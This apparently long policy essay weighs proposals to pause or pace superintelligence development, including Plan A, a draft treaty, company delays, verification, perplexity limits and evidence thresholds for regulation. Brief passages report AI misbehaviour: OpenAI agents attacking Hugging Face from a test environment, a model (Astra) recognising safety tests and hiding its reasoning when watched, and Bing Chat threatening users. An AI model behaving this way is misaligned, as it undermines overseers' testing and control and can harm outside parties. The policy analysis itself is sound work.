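Who builds superintelligence first matters more if the builder is likely to be able to control it. If an American and a Chinese launch each had a 90% chance of killing everyone, the winner's values would matter in only one case in ten, compared with nine in ten if the chance were 10%. People who are very pessimistic about alignment therefore worry less about losing the race than Amodei does. A verified agreement would largely avoid the problem by holding back both countries, but only while the verification worked.

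### A halt that never ends

A pause might also become permanent, in which case nobody would receive the long lives in Bostrom's calculations. The loss would be larger on the impersonal view. A commenter in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* points out that a permanently enforced ban would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity would lose most of its possible future.

The earlier formulas show how likely a permanent halt has to be before that risk outweighs the benefits of waiting. The table assumes that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and that a pause either ends at the best time or never ends.

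| What counts | Risk today | Result of launching now | Result of the best wait | Chance of a permanent halt that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people's lifespans, with Bostrom's death rate | 50% | 700 years | About 910 years, after 9.4 years | 24% |
| Existing people's lifespans, with the actual death rate | 20% | 1,120 years | About 1,215 years, after roughly ten years | 8% |
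| Humanity's survival and future | 20% | 80% chance of success | 97% chance, after about 31 years | 17% |

In the last row, a permanent halt counts as a total loss, like extinction. If a future without superintelligence is half as good as one with it, the figure rises from 17% to 36%. So even people who care mainly about future generations should oppose a pause that is quite likely to be permanent, but can accept a small chance of permanence in return for a large gain in safety.

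Bostrom suggests two ways a temporary pause could go on forever. The first is procrastination. A launch carries an immediate risk and a mostly distant reward, so officials may decide "not today" and repeat the decision each time the new date arrives. He compares them to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water and then balks at the edge. The second could happen even if everyone acts consistently. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always have good personal reasons to wait a few decades, and by then others with the same reasons will have replaced them.

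He thinks competition would probably prevent both as long as several independent developers remained. The danger is greater if one government or international body has broad discretion over the date. This is awkward for defenders of a pause, because the global enforcement that prevents cheating also removes the competition that would eventually end the pause.

A November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong argues that a pause would become permanent because it would drive away the investment needed to build superintelligence. Investors do pay for today's enormous data centers largely because they expect much better models. If governments prohibited those models, investors could move their money elsewhere, chip factories might find other customers, and specialists would retrain.

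Lost investment would certainly slow a restart, but it is much less clear that it would prevent one. People would still have the published research, the existing models and a profitable business selling them. If researchers showed that they could align superintelligence, the expected profits would be at least as large as they are now, so investors would have a strong reason to return. They would stay away permanently only if they believed that governments would never lift the ban, so the argument depends on the political obstacles more than it first appears.

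Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replies that a very long halt is unlikely and that underregulation is by far the larger danger. The history of arms control supports her first point. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, which argues against a pause, also says that pauses and regulation are unlikely to last and would create destructive incentives while they did. Critics can worry about both a pause that collapses and one that never ends, but the more likely one outcome is, the less likely the other must be.

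An opponent of a long pause, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. Such restrictions need not last forever, so the chance of a permanent halt must be lower. Another writer on the forum suggests that a lasting halt wouldn't need a world police state, because regulation could quietly stifle this one field while the rest of society carried on. That seems the most realistic way for a halt to become permanent, because if hardly anyone still wanted to build superintelligence, nobody would have to defend the ban against a determined rival.

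The leading advocates of a ban say they don't want it to last forever. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, writes that he and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds. He argues that the choice is between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly, not between now and never. A ban could still become permanent, though, because the officials who inherit it may not share the advocates' intentions.

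Grace is more persuasive about current policy. No government has imposed even a short halt, and developers are moving quickly, so a permanent halt is a more distant prospect than a badly controlled launch. Her reply is less reassuring about a tightly enforced global ban, which would be designed to survive the pressures that ended earlier treaties. Governments could reduce the danger of such a ban becoming permanent by having it expire unless they renewed it, since procrastination would then tend to end the ban. But it might lapse before anyone had made superintelligence safe.

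### A slowdown until 2040

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed plan for a long but limited delay. It is a year-by-year scenario, called Plan A, of what the group thinks governments should do, not a forecast of what they will do. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the writing, describes the steps:

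1. In the late 2020s, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. They take control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed data centers that both countries can audit.
2. From the early 2030s, companies in both countries train stronger models under a shared limit on capability, which the two governments raise together.
3. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI that is about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in secure data centers, have AI from other companies and countries monitor them, and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment.
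4. Around 2040, if researchers are very certain that the systems are aligned, governments give them control over dangers such as nuclear weapons while people continue to make ordinary policy. Work on superintelligence follows.

The authors also want AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", as Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Axios' *First look*, so that outsiders can check the companies' work. Rodriguez and Cox report that the economy would still roughly double every year during the slowdown. If that is even close to right, most of the lost wealth and many of the deaths counted earlier against delay would be avoided, because AI at the level of top human experts would provide much of what people hoped to get from superintelligence.

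Plan A has a deadline because it expects the agreement to weaken. Treaties break down, and each country might have hidden some of its chips. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. The ten-year estimate depends heavily on slowing research. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, in less than four years 1.5% of today's chips could do what all of them can do now.

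The plan relies on getting useful alignment work from AI that may not be fully aligned, and on keeping that AI contained for years. It also assumes a lot of political skill. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks governments that believed in superintelligence would be more likely to take over the companies than to leave them private. The deal would then be between two state programs, and the openness Kokotajlo wants would be harder to get.

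### A draft treaty with no end date

Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a stricter agreement. It would stop progress before anyone built AGI that could automate AI research. A council led by the United States and China would run it, and other countries would join over time.

The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is well below the current frontier, since even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could continue to use existing models. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, powerful Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations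 a second, a hidden group of 16 would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years.

Governments would end the halt once it was no longer catastrophically dangerous to resume development. They might first require a years-long record of success in alignment, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Leaders could add other conditions, such as a solution to unemployment, but each addition makes a permanent halt more likely. If there were five independent conditions and each had an 80% chance of being met within 30 years, the chance of meeting all five by then would be only about one in three.

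The draft treaty and Plan A differ most over whether AI can solve alignment. Scher and colleagues consider it an irresponsible gamble to rely on early AGI, which may be too weak to solve the problem or too misaligned to help honestly. They accept a halt that could last decades to give people time to solve it. The AI Futures Project thinks a deal probably wouldn't survive that long, and would rather use AI to solve alignment sooner. Someone should prefer Plan A if they trust containment more than treaties, and the draft treaty otherwise.

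### What inspectors would have to check

Both plans assume that the United States and China will try to cheat, so each country must be able to verify the other's compliance for itself.

| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **New chips** | Auditors in the factories; sales only to licensed customers | Tracking through the supply chain, with export controls |
| **Existing chips** | Sales records and searches, expected to find 98.5% | Intelligence, mandatory reporting, power monitoring and surprise inspections |
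| **Use of chips** | Monitoring equipment in licensed data centers, which would take one or two years to develop | Inspectors on site at first, then tamper-resistant controls on the chips |
| **Algorithms** | Some cheap measures to slow progress | A ban on frontier research, checked through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence |

Chips are easier to monitor than research. They are expensive, few companies make them, and large numbers of them use a conspicuous amount of electricity, whereas research can take place on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring research is still feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows, since such methods would be evidence of forbidden research.

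AI could soon make a list of human experts less useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects AI to automate much of AI research. Inspectors would then learn less from interviewing people and more from watching chips, because automated researchers need computing power. The paper also suggests prohibiting research that would undermine verification, such as work on spreading one training run across many small sites.

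The draft treaty is most practical if governments adopt it early. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control every computer that could run it, not just the data centers that could train a new one. The treaty's drafters therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter limits in stages.

### Whether China would agree

The case that China would join a pause is mostly an inference from its interests. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's argument, which does not rest on a Chinese commitment to stop. The project reasons that Chinese leaders share American worries about disruption and loss of control, and that an enforced tie would suit them because they are currently behind. Scher and colleagues, however, judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept a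 halt.

The enforced tie might attract China, but it would require the United States to give up its technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among their proposal's drawbacks. The bargain makes sense for Washington only if it thinks that the lead is too short to be used safely, or that winning the race would be nearly as dangerous as losing it. The Trump administration's talk of winning suggests that it believes neither yet. Plan A recommends what would be good even if its audience probably won't listen, its authors told Axios.

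Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious. Giving up part of a lead is more convincing than a speech, but it also leaves the United States with less to offer in the negotiations. Lifland would accept a deal like either Plan A or the draft treaty.

If talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland's fallback, Plan B, is for the United States to resume development as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down. American officials would need to know how far behind China was, and secrecy would make that hard to judge. Overestimating China's progress would leave safety researchers with less time than they could have had, and underestimating it could lose the United States the race. Attempts to slow China might also push its projects into hiding and make a later agreement harder to reach.

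## Choosing a way to slow down and measuring the delay it gives

Until the United States and China agree on a joint slowdown, any delay has to come from a company or government acting alone. Companies and governments have five main measures to choose from.

| Measure | What it slows | What continues | What it costs | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Withholding a finished model** | Public access to the model | The company's own use of it, and all research | Sales, and some of the lead over rivals | Whether the model is on sale |
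| **Postponing pretraining** | The next model | Research, later training stages and sales | Some of the lead over rivals | Planned and actual start dates, with access to company records |
| **Waiting period** | A new model's help in building its successor | Research with older models, safety work and sales | Slower research | Which research jobs used the new model, with access to usage logs |
| **Cap on computing power for AI research** | Experiments and training runs | Sales, and research that needs few chips | Slower research, and part of a country's lead | The number of chips from outside, but their use only from inside |
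| **Capability threshold** | Models that reach the threshold | Everything below it | Little if the developer can soon show that the model is safe, otherwise an open-ended stop | Test results, provided the model doesn't recognize the tests |

The length of a measure can be a poor guide to its *effective delay*, which is how much later dangerous capabilities arrive because of it. A company can stop one activity for six weeks and lose only a few days of progress if the rest of its research continues.

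### Withholding a finished model

Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos to the public in 2026 because, according to Scientific American, it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to the company, quotes Amodei's later explanation that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Despite the precaution, an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

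In September, OpenAI abandoned the release of a finished model, Astra's successor, after it did worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI #188* says the model would have been GPT-6.1 Astra and that OpenAI still released a cheaper one, GPT-6.1 Sol.

Withholding a model from customers keeps them from misusing it, but gives no protection if the model misbehaves inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. It also does little to slow research, because the developer can keep using the model. The effective delay is therefore close to zero, apart from any delay caused by losing sales that would have paid for research.

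ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count longer release delays as pacing for this reason, but it suggests that they might hardly change the American lead over China. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies held each model for six extra months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. A government that worries mainly about China could easily accept such delays, but they do little about loss of control.

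### Stopping a training run

OpenAI's halt in August 2026 extended further into development. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's safety rules, called the Preparedness Framework, required it to pause development if a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Early evidence suggested that its Astra model had reached that level. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House it planned to delay the release.

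OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the two weeks ended. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. When OpenAI moved Astra's work to more secure systems, it prioritized safety and alignment research.

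The two-week halt left some permanent safeguards. Automated monitors now watch the most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule could matter more than the halt itself, because it can stop a run when something goes wrong.

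OpenAI wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't estimate how much later its next models would arrive. It bore that cost alone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the halt with Meta's decision to speed up.

### Six weeks that become three days

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights from theft. WPXI reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months.

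The AI Futures Project modeled the effect on dangerous capabilities rather than on Anthropic's lead. Lifland reports a median effective delay of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates it.

The two numbers can differ so much because Anthropic's research didn't stop. Its staff and existing models can keep improving training methods, so the postponed model should start from a better design. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the new model makes research 6% faster than the old one does, getting it 42 days late sets progress back by about 2.5 days (42 × 0.06). The 6% is an illustration, not a figure from the AI Futures Project. If each new model made research 50% faster, the same postponement would set progress back by 21 days.

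Amodei can therefore be right that six weeks matters in a close commercial race, and Lifland can also be right that it barely changes the date dangerous AI arrives.

### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic also promised that for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that would make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency lengthen it substantially.

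Lifland gives the effective delay at two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* matches the best people at AI research and fully automates the work of improving AI. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* can automate nearly all white-collar work. If developers kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the median delay would be about two weeks to the first milestone and about four weeks to the second. The 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

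The wait has more effect than the pretraining delay partly because it recurs with every new model and restricts the activity that drives self-improvement. The effect probably grows between the milestones because AI does a larger share of the research by the later one, so withholding the newest model slows progress more. Even then, the total delay is less than the sum of the waits because older models keep working during each one.

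These estimates depend on assumptions that Lifland calls generous. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. The estimates are also medians of wide ranges, and they depend partly on judgments about how much AI will speed up research.

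Anthropic's promise also falls short of the 14-day case in the model. The promise is an experiment that may end, and rivals haven't made the same promise, so they could reach the milestones on their old schedule.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Haggstrom says he thinks 14 days is absurdly short. He had compared Amodei's September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 instead of stopping. After reading the new promise, he decided he should have written 85 instead of 50. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but he values the practice Anthropic will get with the technique. By his figures, a 14-day wait kept up throughout would have several times the effect of the widely reported six-week postponement.

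### Charging deaths to the right delay

People who argue against waiting often multiply the length of a delay by the 170,000 people who die each day. By that method, Anthropic's six-week postponement would cause 7.1 million deaths. But if the postponement delays superintelligence by only two or three days, the right figure is 340,000 to 510,000, before subtracting deaths that superintelligence couldn't prevent.

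| Measure | Effective delay | Deaths by length on paper | Deaths by effective delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | 7.1 million | 340,000 to 510,000 |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work | 2.4 million | 2.4 to 4.8 million |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work | 10 to 15 million | 10 to 26 million |

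The stated length of a pretraining delay overstates by 14 to 21 times how long it sets back AI progress, but the stated length of a waiting period can understate the setback. A waiting period could delay superintelligence by more than the table shows, since both milestones come before superintelligence and the delay seems to grow along the way.

Supporters of a slowdown have to use the same figures. If dangerous AI arrives only three days later, they can't credit Anthropic with giving the world six more weeks to prepare, though they can still count whatever its staff achieve in those six weeks, because better protection for the weights is useful however small the effective delay.

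That makes the postponement potentially worthwhile. With 8.3 billion people alive, 510,000 deaths are equivalent to about 0.006 percentage points of extinction risk. If the security and alignment work lowers the risk by more than that, the expected lives saved exceed even the uncorrected count of deaths. If that work accounts for the full six weeks of delay, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 points. The longest waiting period in the table would require a reduction of about 0.3 points, which is much harder to achieve but still less than McAleese's guess of one point for a year of alignment research.

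### What Amodei wants the law to require

Amodei put the waiting period into an outline for federal legislation with five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test frontier models.
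3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit.** The waiting period prevents recursive self-improvement from running without human involvement.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government can block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

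A regulator would need the findings of risk assessments, tests and evaluators to enforce the speed limit and the thresholds, though these measures wouldn't slow AI development by themselves. Mowshowitz supports all three but doubts that they would constrain companies. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and he notes that Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's AI safety law and a separate policy of its own.

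Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A draft bill that Anthropic had earlier circulated in Congress was much narrower. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Under that test, a model probably couldn't be halted just for evading its monitors.

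### Safety thresholds or computing caps

Lifland supports the first three principles and would accept a government power to block models, but he disagrees with Amodei about how to control the pace of frontier AI development. Amodei's thresholds depend on a *safety case*, which is a developer's evidence-backed argument that a particular model is safe enough to train or use. The AI Futures Project would instead cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development.

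A threshold is attractive because the delay lasts only as long as the safety problem takes to solve, which could be years, or almost no time if a developer can show at once that its model is safe. 80,000 Hours compares this to safety checks on a skyscraper, where the builders work at full speed until an engineer finds a crack, then stop adding floors until they have fixed it.

A threshold works only if someone can detect the danger. Astra recognized about half of its safety tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. A threshold also tends to apply only once a model is close to dangerous, when thieves could already steal it or it might try to escape. Lifland expects decisions to block a model to rest on disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment remains this weak.

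A computing cap avoids those judgments. It can begin long before a model becomes dangerous, and a regulator doesn't need to know whether the model is safe. But it also slows harmless research and, like the draft treaty's limits on training runs, gets weaker as algorithms improve.

The choice between caps and thresholds depends on whether regulators can trust the tests. If they can, thresholds waste less time, but current problems with testing favor caps. A regulator can see a cap weakening and tighten it, but may not notice when a test result is falsely reassuring.

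Caps could cost the United States part of its lead. Gan's scenario assumed that a developer's computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, a developer that gave up half of its chips would fall six months behind its old schedule and stay six months behind if its supply kept growing as fast as before. Six months is nearly the whole American lead by ChinaTalk's estimate. ChinaTalk still expects the United States to keep some of that lead, because Chinese developers are short of chips and would have fewer American advances to follow.

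### Pachocki's common yardstick

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits that rely partly on a measurement called perplexity. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes it as a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, then

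log-perplexity = the average of −ln(*p*) over the whole text

A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7 (*e*^0.99). This means that, on average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, a perplexity of about 2.5.

Pachocki writes that powerful abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared once OpenAI's models fell below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that earlier models had failed at. He expects further abilities somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that he thinks OpenAI may not even be testing for them.

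He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI much better. One possible condition for crossing it is having a replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own conditions. He considers this urgent because AI could help produce a rush of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he has set neither a first limit nor a date. The proposal therefore provides no effective delay yet.

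Perplexity would improve on both of the other approaches in some ways. Developers can track it during pretraining, so a limit could stop a run before the model is finished. It also reflects both better algorithms and extra chips. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers it to computing power alone for that reason.

However, a perplexity limit doesn't capture capability gains made after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though later training and longer reasoning had made OpenAI's models far more capable. Pachocki acknowledges the weakness and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

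Scores from different companies aren't comparable either. Their models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. A shared limit would need a common test set, scored in a way that doesn't depend on how each model divides text. An independent body would have to keep the test set secret, because a company that trained on it could lower its score without building a better model. A regulator enforcing the limit would also have to guard against companies making their models look worse than they are.

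Even with a perfect measurement, developers would only know when to stop. They would still need safety tests, or some better evidence, to decide when they had met the conditions for continuing.

### Checking a company that slows itself down

Nobody outside Anthropic saw its original start date for pretraining, and Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside will see the new one either. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough to proceed. Whatever its motives, this makes the six-week delay hard to credit or criticize.

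There is some independent reason to believe the delay happened. In an investor prospectus filed on October 26, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights better. Because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal penalties, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something. Outsiders still can't use the prospectus to check the dates or the work.

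The 14-day wait is harder to verify. Anthropic hasn't promised to publish a log of which research jobs use a new model, and it decides what counts as safety research rather than capability research. The distinction is often unclear, because a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

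The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. It compares this problem to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

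Amodei proposes embedding evaluators inside AI companies. His September essay compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that neither they nor their counterparts at OpenAI have an employee's full access, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

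An evaluator with limited access could still confirm that a company had postponed a pretraining run, provided the evaluator had recorded the original start date in advance. Pretraining occupies many chips for a long time, so the company's scheduling records would show when it began. To confirm a waiting period, the evaluator would have to examine every research job that used the new model and judge which ones were safety work. The waiting period gives the longer effective delay but would be much easier to break unnoticed. A law could narrow that difference by requiring companies to log each use of a new model during the wait and give evaluators the complete log.

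## Deciding when the evidence is enough for governments to act

Legally binding measures, such as a waiting period or a cap on computing power, need a government willing to impose them before anyone can prove the danger. Governments therefore face the *evidence dilemma*, a choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that acting too early may entrench a rule that doesn't work.

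The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put more weight on whether a mistake could be reversed. It said that if capabilities jumped suddenly, waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. Acting too early and waiting too long are both worse when the effects can't be undone, so how much evidence a government needs depends partly on how reversible each mistake would be.

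### How likely a danger has to be

Let *p* be the chance that a danger is real, *F* the cost of a rule that turns out to be a false alarm, and *L* the cost of acting too late. Imposing the rule wastes (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, and doing without it loses *p* × *L*. The rule is worthwhile when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *L*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a needless rule costs $10 billion if Congress can easily repeal it and $90 billion if it stays in force for many years. Suppose also that repairable harm costs $90 billion and lasting harm costs $990 billion.

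| | People can repair the harm | The harm is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| **Congress can easily repeal the rule** | Act above 10% | Act above 1% |
| **The rule is hard to repeal** | Act above 50% | Act above 8% |

Of the four cases, a danger with a 5% chance of being real would justify a rule only in the one where the harm is lasting and the rule is easy to repeal.

The table assumes that the rule works. If the rule prevented only a tenth of the harm, the top-left threshold would rise from 10% to 53%, so a badly aimed rule needs much stronger evidence than a well-aimed one.

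Waiting can also be the better choice when the danger is above the threshold. Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being real, and a year of study would show whether it is. If it is real, there is a 10% chance that the harm comes during that year. An easily repealed rule imposed now would waste $8 billion on average. If people could repair the harm, waiting would lose only $1.8 billion on average, so the government should wait. If they couldn't, waiting would lose about $20 billion on average, so the government should act now. If the year of study settled nothing, a government that waited would have taken the risk for no benefit.

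The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Car insurers can estimate probabilities from past accidents, and poker players can work them out from the rules of the game. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. The harm a restriction could do is just as uncertain, since it might make the catastrophe it is meant to prevent more likely.

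They are right that the formula can't settle most disputes. If serious people's estimates run from 0.1% to 50%, all four thresholds in the table fall within that range. The formula is more useful for finding measures that are worthwhile on almost any estimate. A reporting rule that cost $10 million and prevented a tenth of the repairable harm would be worthwhile at a probability of about 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They want policies that are helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

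### The case for unhurried rules

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change society at the speed of other general-purpose technologies, because organizations take a long time to adopt new tools. They also expect companies to try an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so that most faults are found while they are still easy to fix. If they are right, governments have time to learn, and the main danger of early rules is that they target the wrong thing.

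Their main example is *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licenses, export controls or bans on publishing models' weights. It makes sense if the danger is a superintelligence that escapes control, but it can increase the danger from ordinary misuse. Fewer companies would build models, so more of the economy would depend on the same few systems and share their weaknesses, and fewer researchers would have the access they need to find them.

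Early rules can also lead to stricter ones. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that controls on AI would have to keep getting stricter because rivals can match the best models within months. A government that began by restricting releases might go on to restrict open models, and then the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance how far they would go.

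A weak rule can also discourage better practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries about "a sort of false baseline of safety" in an interview for Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Companies that might have competed to be safest could instead meet only the legal minimum. The risk is plausible, but it depends on companies competing on safety without a rule, which the commercial pressure described earlier often discourages.

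The history of encryption partly supports the argument for patience. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that officials should always have a way to read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But this history also shows that governments can reverse a mistaken restriction, which reduces the harm from a false alarm.

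Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on *resilience*, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, rather than on restricting AI. When computer worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested their software automatically and got better at distributing fixes, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. For biological weapons, resilience would include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

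Many of these policies are what Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" measures. These include research on risks, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report serious incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that other measures, such as encouraging open models and more competition, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

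Resilience is a good answer to harm that society can survive and repair, but it does little against a launch that kills everyone. The case for unhurried policy is therefore strongest for people who think such a catastrophe is very unlikely or would give plenty of warning. Resilience also needs governments to act. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little to build it, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company.

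### The case against waiting

Waiting for evidence is sensible only if someone is producing it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the companies best placed to study the danger have reasons not to publish what they find. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to put known hazards in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

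Some harms are harder to study than others, and a good safety record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes made the warnings easier to discount. A government that counts only harm that has already happened will tend to overlook the risk of rare disasters.

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's defense in the 1960s. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024 members of Congress opposed a California AI bill in similar terms. The comparison shows that an industry can delay regulation by demanding proof, but not that the demand is wrong for AI. By 1965 researchers had studied the health of many smokers, while nobody can yet study a superintelligence.

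The paper makes a better argument by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release. *Process* regulation governs how they go about it, for example by making them register a model or report its risks. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would produce the missing evidence.

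They list 15 such rules, none of which requires assuming that any particular risk is real. The list includes registering frontier models, independent risk assessments, records of computing power, plans for shutting a model down, and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

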